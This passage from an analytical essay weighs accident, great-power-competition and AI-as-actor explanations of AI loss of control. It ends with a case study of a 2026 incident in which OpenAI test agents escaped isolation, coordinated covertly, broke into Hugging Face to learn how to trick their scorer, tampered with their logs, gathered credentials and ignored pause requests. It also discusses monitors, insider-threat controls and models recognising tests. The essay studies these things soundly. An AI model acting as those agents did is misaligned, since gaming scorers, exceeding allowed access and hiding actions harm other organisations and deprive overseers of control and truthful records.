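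Anarchy explains why nobody can forbid a dangerous AI project in another country, and fear of rivals explains why a government might want one. But two laboratories could be under the same pressure and skip the same tests, and only one might lose control of its system, because of what that system had learned in training and how well it could get around its restrictions. Waltz used this kind of reasoning against people who blamed war on human nature, which was the same in the peace of 1910 as in the war of 1914. Pechlivanis (2012), in *Anarchy and War*, replies that anarchy was also the same in both years. Rivalry between states likewise does not explain why one hurried project fails and another does not.

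Pechlivanis also reports Hidemi Suganami's objection that the absence of something permits war only if its presence would make war impossible. A world government would not make war impossible, because civil wars happen under governments. Pechlivanis compares Waltz's argument to saying that a sick man died because he took no medicine, without mentioning the illness. Similarly, a world government could end the AI race, but its own laboratory could still lose control of a system, and nobody is yet sure that there is a way to prevent that.

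The first premise is true but proves little, because an accident that follows a decision can still have other causes. The second is only partly true, because companies make many of the decisions, and they worry mainly about other companies. Lindsay blames arrogant technologists, people who profit from hype, and general ignorance, none of which is a state acting on its fears. His essay is therefore a better defence of the tool view than of the state-centred view.

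Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because explaining why somebody built a machine does not by itself explain what the machine did. The argument also needs the premise that developers who choose to be careful will keep control. Most models of the AI race include the same assumption, because they set the residual alignment risk to zero.

Defenders can answer that Waltz never claimed to explain particular wars and that few scholars criticize him for this. He compared his theory to a theory of markets, which can describe the pressures on firms without describing how any one firm is run. Similarly, a theory of states could explain why the danger of losing control persists, while engineers explain each case. This position is sensible but modest, because it deliberately leaves alignment out of the theory.

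### Four combinations of race and alignment

Another way to test the claim is to vary its supposed cause and the alignment problem separately. Here, alignment counts as solved when developers have a method that reliably gives a system the goals they intend, and can check that it has worked. There is a race when developers expect to lose something important to rivals if they are slow. The table shows chances of disaster from the earlier illustration, in which competition held safety effort to 0.6 and the residual risk was 0.3.

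| | Alignment unsolved | Alignment solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | Haste and ignorance both add to the danger (0.58) | Developers lose control only if they skip the method that works (0.40) |
| **No race** | Some danger remains however careful the developer is (0.30) | Only ordinary blunders or malice remain (0 in the illustration) |

A race with alignment unsolved is the case closest to the situation in 2026, but it is the least useful for deciding who is right, because both sides expect trouble. If a laboratory lost control of a system tomorrow, those who blame the race would point to the tests the laboratory had skipped, and those who blame the technical problem would point to the goal the system had learned.

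The most telling case against this claim is a hypothetical careful developer without rivals. Only one international laboratory is allowed to build advanced AI, and no state fears another. The laboratory has no deadline, and its staff run every test they can think of. The system passes because it behaves well whenever misbehaving would fail. After some years the staff deploy it, and then they find that they cannot correct it.

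Defenders can reasonably reply that a truly careful laboratory would have kept waiting, so its decision to deploy must show impatience or overconfidence, which are ordinary failings of organizations. That may often be true. But how long the laboratory ought to wait depends on how hard alignment is and on whether its tests can reveal a hidden problem, and a theory of state behaviour addresses neither. If no amount of testing would be enough, the laboratory stays safe only by never building the system. Defenders who make this reply also give up the second premise, because they attribute the disaster to the failings of one organization rather than to the fears of states.

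The by-product claim is much stronger when states are racing to build something well understood. If a reliable method of alignment existed but took an extra year, rival states might skip it, much as Uber's engineers turned off a working brake, and their rivalry would then explain the whole disaster. If the method was quick and cheap, they would have little reason not to use it. They might still go to war, and Mueller thinks the most likely route from an AI race to war is that one state attacks a rival's AI project before it succeeds. But each state would keep control of its own system, so a fierce race does not always lead to loss of control.

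Even if alignment were solved and there were no race, somebody could still forget to apply the alignment method or refuse to. Theories of accidents and of crime can account for these cases, and the by-product claim adds nothing to their explanations.

It is hard to say how much of the danger is due to the race, because the race's share depends on whether alignment is solved first. Ending the race while alignment is unsolved removes 48 percent of the danger. Solving alignment first lowers the risk from 0.58 to 0.40, and ending the race then removes the remaining 0.40, which is 69 percent of the original risk. The by-product claim is true only if the risk from a careful developer without rivals is zero, and no study of how states behave can show that.

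### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to loss of control that, unlike most such stories, has no moment when things go wrong. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order.

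AI could gradually remove this need for people. Companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to companies that didn't. As AI did more of the work, governments would come to rely on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries funded by oil, whose governments depend less on their people and can more easily ignore them. An army of machines would not refuse orders, and a government with enough surveillance could stop a protest before it began.

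Using one institution to repair another might only move the problem. If the state distributed the wealth AI produced, for example, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but have little influence. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot meet their basic needs.

Gradual loss of control does not require any AI system to seize power, and each system may do just what its owner asks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. This stretches the meaning of loss of control a little, because people might still be able to switch off any particular system. But they could not do without all the systems at once, so they could no longer correct the direction in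 which the systems together were taking them.

Loss of control through many separate adoptions of AI is hard to call an accident, since nothing breaks. It does not require a reckless state either, because each adoption might be reasonable on its own, and a government could approve every one after careful study. The by-product claim faces a further difficulty because Waltz assumes that states want at least to survive, and here they do, perhaps with larger economies and stronger armies than before, so a scholar who judged the outcome by the security of states might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

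Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states as one of several causes. Defenders of the claim can cite this, since a country that kept humans in charge of its defence and administration could fall behind one that did not, and fear of rivals would speed up the whole process. But the other causes they list include cheaper administration, rulers' wish for obedient officials, and many people's enjoyment of the company of AI, all of which would remain without rivalry between states.

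The scenario is also a problem for the other side of the debate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that solving alignment in the usual sense, by aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions, would not be enough to prevent it. Their argument supports the broader idea behind the by-product claim, that incentives can lead people to lose control without machines rebelling, but counts against the narrower idea that these incentives all come from states.

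It is unclear how likely any of this is. The case for it consists of economic reasoning and historical comparison. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in such scenarios and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But the by-product claim is about every path to loss of control, so even one plausible path that it explains badly counts against it, whether or not that path is the most likely.

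### What drops out

A scholar who accepts the by-product claim overlooks how hard alignment is. Two worlds could have the same states, fears and budgets, yet researchers in one might find a reliable alignment method within a year while those in the other search for fifty years without success. A theory based only on state behaviour would give the same forecast for both.

Defenders can reply that theories of states often take in technical facts. Fearon's chapter, for example, depends on submarines being hard to find, decoys being cheap, and some missiles being able to change course unpredictably. The difficulty of alignment could enter the theory in the same way, as a fact about the technology that changes what states stand to gain or lose. This is a good reply and probably the best way to repair the state-centred view, but it means giving up the by-product claim, because the theory's conclusions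 would then depend on alignment just as Fearon's depend on nuclear weapons.

The claim also leaves out the system's own part in events. People at OpenAI decided to run the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, but nobody chose the steps the agents took to get in. The company's decisions explain why the agents were running but not why they then acted as they did, which anyone trying to stop them would have needed to know.

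Defenders of the claim can say that states have always acted through people who sometimes exceed their orders, and that scholars still explain wars by the aims of states. The comparison is fair. Theorists can usually ignore disobedient soldiers because governments can discipline them, though Sagan's work on nuclear forces shows what theorists miss by ignoring them. Similarly, a theory that ignores what AI systems do misses little as long as people can halt them, as they did in July. It would miss much more if people could not halt them, which is the situation the theory is supposed to explain.

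Finally, the claim leaves out the possibility that the winner of a race could not control the system it built. States fear a rival's superintelligence because they expect the rival to use it against them. If nobody can control such a system, the rival could not use it that way, and a government would have as much reason to fear its own project as anyone else's.

Defenders can answer that states know how to handle weapons that endanger their owners. Fearon lists the difficulty of keeping its own population healthy as one reason a state may hold back from using germ weapons. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might already doubt whether Washington could control AGI that an American company had built. If leaders understood that they would lose control, their interest in survival should make them stop.

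This is true, so the same interest can lead a state either to rush or to hold back, depending on what its leaders believe about alignment. If they wrongly believe they can control a system, they may act entirely in what they see as their state's interest and still lose control of it.

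## Treating the AI system as an actor

Scholars who find both descriptions too narrow can look for a better one within security studies. The field already has theories about subordinates who disobey and rivals who grow too strong to resist, and some writers have begun applying both to AI. If an AI system is treated as a disobedient subordinate, it is no longer seen as a tool, but people are still in charge, at least to begin with. Treating it as a rival power also means giving up the state-centred view, because something other than a state could then dominate world politics.

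### Officers who might not obey

A government that keeps an army gives weapons to people who could refuse its orders or turn on it. In *Armed servants*, Feaver (2003) analyses this danger with principal–agent theory, which economists developed for cases such as a shareholder who hires a manager. The principal wants a job done, but the agent who does it may want something else and usually knows more about what is going on. In Feaver's version, the principals are elected civilians and the agents are military officers. Officers "work" when they do what the civilians want and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences, even if they do so energetically.

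The civilians' main decision is how closely to watch the officers. Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, which summarizes the theory, notes that civilians tend to monitor less intrusively when monitoring is more burdensome. Officers then weigh the chance that civilians will catch and punish them. Suppose an officer would gain 10 by ignoring an order and lose 50 if punished. The officer does better by obeying only if the chance of punishment is above one in five. Civilians can raise that chance, raise the penalty, or appoint officers who share their goals and so gain little by disobeying.

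Punishment is uncertain even when everyone can see the disobedience. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare Harry Truman, who dismissed Douglas MacArthur for insubordination during the Korean War, with Bill Clinton, who kept Colin Powell even though Powell had scuttled Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

Much of the principal-agent framework fits AI. Developers cannot follow everything their systems do, and the expense of monitoring tempts them to do less of it. Misalignment is a gap between the principal's goals and the agent's.

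Punishment is much harder to transfer to AI systems. Punishing an officer is supposed to deter that officer and others, whereas retraining a system that has misbehaved changes the system itself. Retraining could deter a system only if the system foresaw it and had a goal that retraining would remove. Such a system would obey for as long as it expected to be caught, so it would pass any test it recognized as a test. If it saw a way to escape permanently, it would estimate the chance of punishment as close to zero. If that chance were one in 1,000, the penalty in the officer's example would have to exceed 10,000 to make obedience worthwhile.

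Outside threats also seem to affect control of AI differently from control of armed forces. *Agency Theory*, a review essay on Feaver's book, reports the political scientist Michael Desch's argument that civilian control of the military is weakest when outside threats are lowest. Some AI developers, by contrast, give fear of rivals as their reason for relaxing safeguards.

Calculation also does not fully explain why officers obey. *Principled Agents* (2017) revises the theory to include the culture of the armed services. An officer who has sworn an oath and spent twenty years among people who take it seriously may follow an order even when nobody is watching. Alignment researchers are trying to produce a similar disposition in machines, but they cannot rely on the upbringing and shared experience that produce it in people.

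### Insiders who know the safeguards

Scott Sagan used the history of nuclear weapons to test theories of accidents, and later studied people who betray the organizations they work for. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They draw lessons from spies, bodyguards, banks and casinos as well as nuclear sites.

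One of their lessons applies directly to describing AI loss of control as an accident. Many people in nuclear security trained as engineers or safety specialists and learned to protect against natural disasters and accidents. They tend to assume that a system will keep working if it blocks the routes its designers thought of. But an insider studies the safeguards and looks for another route. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

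At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited, staff turned off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work in the next building kept setting it off. Anyone planning a theft would have known to wait for Thursday. An AI agent with access to a company's internal files could learn of a similar gap.

Bunn and Sagan are sceptical of most standard precautions, and AI changes each of them:

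| Precaution | Experience with people | What changes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | The spy Aldrich Ames passed lie detector tests | Developers can run thousands of tests and examine internal activity, but a system may recognize a test |
| Reports of odd behaviour | In a study of computer sabotage, 97 percent of culprits had already worried colleagues or supervisors, and their organizations ignored the signs | Logs can record far more than colleagues notice, if somebody reads them |
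| Two people for each sensitive task | In one database, about 10 percent of crimes involved several insiders | Copies of one model may share the same goal |
| Fair treatment of staff | 92 percent of the sabotage cases followed a setback at work, such as a demotion | There may be no grievance to remove |

Vetting looks like the most promising measure for AI at first, because a test can be repeated 10,000 times and a job interview can't. But those tests are valuable only if the system doesn't know it is being tested. Guards at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee earned "outstanding" scores in mock attacks until 2003, when their managers had been telling them up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. An AI system may not need a tip-off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that leading systems can often tell when people are testing them, and sometimes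 behave differently as a result.

Loyalty cannot replace vetting. Indira Gandhi refused to move Sikh guards away from her house after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, partly because she thought it would damage her reputation for treating all communities equally. Two of them, one a personal favourite, killed her in October 1984. Even loyal staff may give way under pressure. In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two bank managers to make the managers help them open a vault. Outsiders can manipulate an AI system with cleverly worded inputs, which may have much the same effect as threatening an employee's family.

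An insider can be a threat without meaning any harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of an insider threat requires malice, and Bunn and Sagan think this is too narrow. They mention Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear plant to show that it needed better security and to earn a reward. A guard does not need to know such a person's motive to stop him. This makes the study of insiders useful for AI, where people disagree about whether a system has motives at all.

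### Nadella's proposal

*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced AI models as insider risks. He reasoned that engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour to its training data or internal numbers, as they could trace older software's behaviour to particular lines of code. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. Any capable actor with such access, he argued, can make mistakes, and an attacker can compromise it.

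Companies already know how to manage powerful employees by checking who is acting, limiting what each person can reach, and keeping records. Nadella wants the same for AI, with the controls outside the model so that it cannot change them. His seven principles include using more than one model for important work, never letting a model check itself, and keeping tamper-proof records that people can read. An authorized person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. In Sydney in November, he added that each agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail (Neely, 2026, *Treat your AI models as insider risk*).

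Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, deliberately sets alignment aside. He writes that models are not necessarily malicious, and that the best system will be the one that requires the least trust in the model. A company can therefore adopt his proposal without deciding whether its models have goals. He also wants models to show their reasoning in readable form, but says companies cannot depend on it because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model's reports match what it does.

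The proposal is sensible, and most of it would also help against ordinary errors and thieves. Its weakness is that people do not keep to the rules, a problem Bunn and Sagan found nearly everywhere. Bunn and Sagan describe guards who turned off intrusion detectors because they were tired of false alarms. The approach also assumes that the people in charge understand the insider's work well enough to judge it and are strong enough to enforce their decision. Both assumptions hold for an employee but may not hold for an AI system much more capable than its supervisors.

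### A power above the states

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, takes up that possibility. They wrote it in October 2026 for international relations scholars, who they think have focused too much on AI built for narrow tasks. They argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would carry three risks.

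The first is that a country might lose the race it started. At most one side can win, and Rendall and colleagues see no guarantee that it would be the United States.

The second is war. Leaders in a hurry might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. They would also struggle to judge who was ahead, since a cyberattack might already have weakened one side without its knowledge. Two countries could then go to war, each expecting to win. A state that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, although Rendall and colleagues doubt that either nuclear power would readily do this over research that looked harmless.

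The third risk is that humanity loses control of AI altogether. This risk is described as new because past arms races already involved the other two, falling behind and provoking a war. It differs from the risk of nuclear war, which could also destroy both sides but would have no winner, because the AI itself could win.

Rendall and colleagues argue, in the field's own terms, that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace the anarchy among states with a hierarchy and put itself at the top. If the superintelligence escaped its makers' control, it might take that place instead, as the "hierarch". They call any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete".

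They also notice a conflict between the second and third risks. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to prevent it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance between neorealism and the argument that advanced AI would seek power. In neorealism, a state needs power whether its government wants to spread a religion or enrich its citizens, because either aim requires the state to survive, and survival under anarchy takes power. Similarly, an AI system could pursue almost any goal more effectively if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Competition adds to the pressure to seek power. Leaders will want AI that serves their own interests, and states that do not put power first may lose influence to those that do.

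Comparing an AI system to a state is helpful but has limits. Waltz thought too much power could hurt a state because others would join forces against it. An AI system stronger than everyone else combined would have less reason to hold back. A weaker one under firm human authority would be more like a citizen than a state, and trying to gain power could get it shut down. The comparison is therefore more useful for understanding a system that has already escaped human control than for explaining why one would try to escape.

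Such a system could be hard to stop because it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its code to weak foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. The AI would then be using the rivalry between states for its own purposes, which would be hard to describe with a theory that counts only states as actors.

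Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh go furthest in their view of what such a system could do. In *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), which Rendall and colleagues quote, they write that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". The article links the problem of controlling it to public safety and republican constitutionalism. Inoguchi (2008), reviewing Deudney's earlier history of republican ideas about security, *Bounding Power*, praises it as a masterly contribution to the revival of classical political theory. Writers in the republican tradition feared both the absence of government and unrestrained government. The tradition suits this problem better than neorealism does, since it treats unchecked power as dangerous whoever holds it. But its usual remedy is to divide power among bodies that can check each other, and people could hardly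 check a being with godlike powers, so they would have to set the limits before it existed.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is less gloomy about life under such a ruler. In a simple model, even a greedy superintelligence would stop short of taking everything under "surprisingly weak conditions", partly because a ruler with a lasting stake in its subjects' output does better by leaving them enough to go on producing. This seems right as long as people produce something the ruler wants, which may not last if machines come to do all the work more cheaply. The argument also addresses only how badly people would fare once they had lost control.

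### Bargaining with an AI system

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and have roughly human abilities. He excludes far stronger systems because they would have no need to bargain with people, just as people have no need to bargain with ants.

The analysis uses the bargaining model of war that James Fearon, the sceptic about superintelligence, set out in 1995. Two sides want shares of a pot worth 1. War destroys a fraction *d* of it, and the winner takes what is left. If side A wins with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. The total, 1 − *d*, is less than the whole pot, so some division always leaves both sides better off than fighting. With even chances and a fifth of the pot destroyed, war is worth 0.4 to each side, and both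 should prefer any deal that gives each more than that.

Wars happen anyway, and Goldstein thinks their usual causes would be especially strong between people and AI. One cause is disagreement about who would win. Suppose A thinks it has a 70 percent chance of victory, B thinks it has a 60 percent chance, and war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. A then expects to get 56 percent of the original value from war, and B expects 48 percent. These add up to 104 percent, so no division can satisfy both. People and AI systems have never fought a war from which they could learn their chances. Test scores do not translate into odds of victory, and many people might assume that a machine could never resist them.

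Another cause of conflict is a shift in power, because the side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain. Suppose the two sides divide a pot worth 1 in each of two periods, war destroys 20 percent of the pot, and the winner of an early war keeps what is left in both periods. People have an 80 percent chance of winning now but only a 5 percent chance later. War now is worth 0.64 per period to them, or 1.28 in total. If they wait, the AI side will accept no less than 0.76 in the second period, which leaves people at most 0.24. Even if it gave them the entire pot in the first period, their total would be only 1.24, so they should fight now. If their later chance were 30 percent, they could get up to 1.44 by waiting, and a deal would be possible. AI systems might improve suddenly or help to improve themselves, so the more dangerous case is realistic.

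This also explains why an off-switch would be so hard to negotiate. A system that accepts one becomes weaker and then has only people's word that they will not use it. People who let a system improve itself face the same problem, since they become weaker relative to the system and have only its word that it will not use its new power against them.

Goldstein's third cause concerns how a war might spread. Enemies sometimes limit a war without a formal agreement by respecting obvious lines, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. An AI system may have no territory, cities or civilians, so the two sides would share few such lines.

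The model can apply even if AI systems do not form a state. Goldstein points out that most wars today are civil wars, and that a single system, a swarm of copies or a loose alliance could take part. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar situation as a security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain power over them and the AI expects them to shut it down. Each might strike first even if both would rather cooperate. Totschnig (2023) argues in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that earlier writers neglected this possibility because they concentrated on systems that carry out their instructions in unexpected ways.

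Goldstein takes AI seriously enough as an actor to suggest letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, or even giving them territory, in addition to measuring them better and capping their abilities. Readers who find this absurd will probably doubt the premise that AI systems can have interests to bargain over.

### Aims without consciousness

One reason to doubt that AI systems should be treated as actors is Lindsay's view that computers have no stake in anything. Rendall and colleagues reply that AI need not be conscious to be dangerous. Developers train systems to pursue increasingly complex strategies, and those strategies have the same effects whether or not the system experiences anything. Goldstein adds that AI companies build goal-directed systems on purpose, because a system meant to replace workers must plan and carry out long tasks.

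An actor might be anything whose behaviour people predict best by asking what it is trying to achieve. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves better by assuming that it is trying to win, since few people could work them out from its code. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, however, adds nothing to a description of its switch. Attributing goals to a system is justified only if it helps predict what the system will do in circumstances where a simpler description fails.

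Security scholars already apply a standard like this to states. They explain France's behaviour by its interests, although France has no consciousness of its own. States, unlike AI systems, consist of people with feelings and aims, but neorealists do not derive a state's interests from its citizens' feelings, and Sagan's work shows how far a state can be from a single mind. If predictive success justifies treating states as actors, it is hard to see why only machines should have to be conscious to qualify.

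This standard may exclude many current AI systems, or include them only on some tasks. A model whose goal changes with its instructions is not much like a state with lasting interests. It can also be unclear whether the actor is the model, one running copy of it, or a team of copies. Goldstein regards this as a detail, arguing that the structure of the conflict matters more than the make-up of the parties. But it would matter a great deal to someone who has to decide which system to shut down.

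Calling a system an actor in this sense does not make it responsible for what it does or excuse the company that runs it. Employers are still answerable for much of what their employees do at work. Nadella likewise says that a company using a model remains responsible, whatever assurances the model's provider has given.

### How much evidence there is

Another objection is that nobody has seen an AI system act as a power in its own right. Rendall and colleagues point to examples of deception and to systems that knowingly broke rules to get a reward. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They do not claim that disaster is certain, and they quote the researcher Rose Hadshar's conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either way.

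They answer Fearon's complaint that nobody can usefully define something beyond human imagination by arguing that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has become a real risk. This is a fair answer about probability, but it is less help to a planner, who still needs some idea of what a superintelligence could not do.

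They also argue that people should take the danger seriously even if it probably isn't real, because so much is at stake. That is a good reason for research and caution, but it does not by itself justify any particular measure. If it did, it would also justify Fearon's extreme case of destroying all AI research.

There is much stronger evidence for viewing AI as a disobedient agent than as a rival power. AI agents have evaded their supervisors' restrictions in documented cases. No AI system has yet bargained with a government or held out against one, so the case for treating AI as a rival power rests mainly on reasoning about what more capable systems would do.

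### Who gains from the alarm

Scholars call it "securitization" when speakers justify emergency measures by persuading an audience that something threatens its survival. These speakers often gain money or authority, and critics suspect the same is happening with AI. An essay excerpted in RealClearBooks' *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) argues that the idea of superintelligence has "colonized our collective imagination".

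Rendall and colleagues are similarly suspicious of the idea of a race with China. Much of the lobbying behind it comes from the technology industry. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. They add that many of the experts who signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war are independent of the industry.

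This answers only part of the charge, since a company can profit both from fear of China and from a reputation for building something almost too powerful to control. But a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it, and because the experts are independent, commercial interest does not explain all the concern.

A more serious worry is that describing AI as a rival power might lead governments to attack it. In Goldstein's model, the expectation that an opponent will soon be stronger is itself a cause of war. Leaders who came to see AI as a rising power might strike early, and the data centres they attacked could belong to another nuclear state. Treating AI as an insider risk carries less of this danger, because a company can restrict a model's access without anybody declaring an emergency.

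## What each description recommends, tested on the OpenAI intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes this as the first publicly documented case in which a leading developer's own models breached another company's systems and both companies confirmed it. The case is good for comparing remedies because investigators published enough detail to show what each might have changed.

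### Ten weeks in OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The company writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it ran these tests without some of the safeguards it applies to customers' models, to learn what the models could do. It meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they got around both restrictions. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released that month, played a smaller part.

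| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving each other messages and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this late in the month |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared internal service until it failed | Security staff began repairs, which also wiped the agents' message board |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and regained internet access | OpenAI had resumed the tests |
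| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intruder and shut it out |
| 13–19 July | Gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–21 July | Stopped when OpenAI halted the tests | An alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it told Hugging Face and the public |

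METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated what happened from 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they found that 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages on the message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

The two groups also corrected the early accounts of the motive. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents wanted the solutions to the test, so Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?"), compared them to an exam candidate who leaves the hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. But METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce the right answers without solving the problems. The agents expected the automated scorer to check how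 they had got those answers, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They also tampered with the records of their actions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the answers were obtained, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

### The intrusion as an accident

Nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in, and it could happen only because several separate weaknesses combined. The software had flaws that nobody knew about, some of the test problems may have been impossible, and the usual monitoring was off. A shared service connected agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, the kind of hidden link Perrow associated with interactive complexity.

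The coupling, however, was loose, because the trouble developed over ten weeks and people had several chances to intervene. The team that noticed the messages and internet access in late May did not get the warning to the leaders who handled the outage in July. OpenAI also found that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. The intrusion was therefore probably not a normal accident in Perrow's narrow sense. It looks more like the organizational drift that Barkett and colleagues describe.

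The accident description does not easily explain what happened after the repair. Within days of losing their message board and their route to the internet, the agents had found new versions of both. The behaviour was also not confined to one model or company. DeepLearning.AI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models that month and found that all of them tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, at rates between 8 and 14 percent. If one company's bad luck or carelessness fully explained the behaviour, other companies' models should have done better.

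Someone who sees the intrusion as an accident will want to find its causes and warn everyone who might have the same problem. METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had by then listed 44 cases in which a leading company's agent acted against its user's wishes, escaped from a test or made up its results.

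### The intrusion as a product of competition

The evidence for haste is indirect, but each piece suggests that caution and speed were in conflict. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used them on many training runs but not on these tests. It restarted the tests within days of an outage whose cause it had not fully understood. When it tightened its controls after the intrusion, it wrote that it was doing so "at the cost of research velocity".

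OpenAI does not say in either statement that it was worried about its rivals. Some of what looks like corner-cutting also had a safety purpose, since a company cannot learn how dangerous a model might be if it tests only a restrained version. A developer without competitors would run such tests too, and might run more of them, but it would have less excuse for running them without monitoring them. DeepLearning.AI's commentators concluded that whoever removes known safety measures is responsible for what follows, a judgement that applies whether or not there is a race.

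Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, connects the case more directly to relations between states. An American company's models had attacked another American company, and a Chinese model helped with the defence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Beijing firm Z.ai. This complicates the view of AI as only a contest between two countries, because a rival's product made an American company safer that week.

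Competition can explain why nobody was watching the agents closely, but not why the agents misbehaved. Those who blame the race want to slow it, and some of them work for the companies in it. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including senior staff from the major Western laboratories, have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

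### The intrusion as the act of a system with its own aim

The agents were trying to satisfy a scorer they believed was checking their methods, a goal nobody at OpenAI had given them. They divided up the work, found ways around obstacles and hid what they were doing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorized, but carried on. OpenAI attributes part of this behavior to training. During one run that contributed to the research model, attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment became more common, and the training then reinforced them.

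Unlike a stuck valve's, the agents' behaviour depended on a safeguard. They altered their records because they expected the scorer to read them. They made much less effort to hide from people. When OpenAI later ran its monitors over the agents' written reasoning, the monitors were very good at spotting the activity, so the plans were visible in that reasoning.

However, it is hard to see the agents as a single actor. They got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and one called the takeover of Hugging Face's machines "clearly unethical". Another had doubts until a fellow agent told it to go ahead and set a deadline. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to compromise computer systems during the tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. A state's interest in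 survival does not vary so much with its surroundings. Some agents did go beyond the test. OpenAI reports that they stopped considering their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles the power-seeking that Rendall and colleagues worry about. But the group was poorly coordinated and people could still halt it, so a dishonest insider is a better comparison than a rival power.

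The practical difference between the accident and actor descriptions is clearest in the first week of July. Security staff found a fault, repaired it and let the tests resume, which is reasonable after a breakdown. If they had suspected that the agents were trying to get out, they would have had reason to keep the agents switched off until somebody could explain what the agents had been trying to do. OpenAI took this more cautious course after the second episode and locked the research model away.

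### Incident reports, warning levels and emergency plans

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND described several of the weaknesses that the intrusion exposed a year later. They found that governments and companies had no common framework for analysing loss of control and no clear thresholds for declaring an emergency. Detection relied mostly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

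They recommend, among other things:

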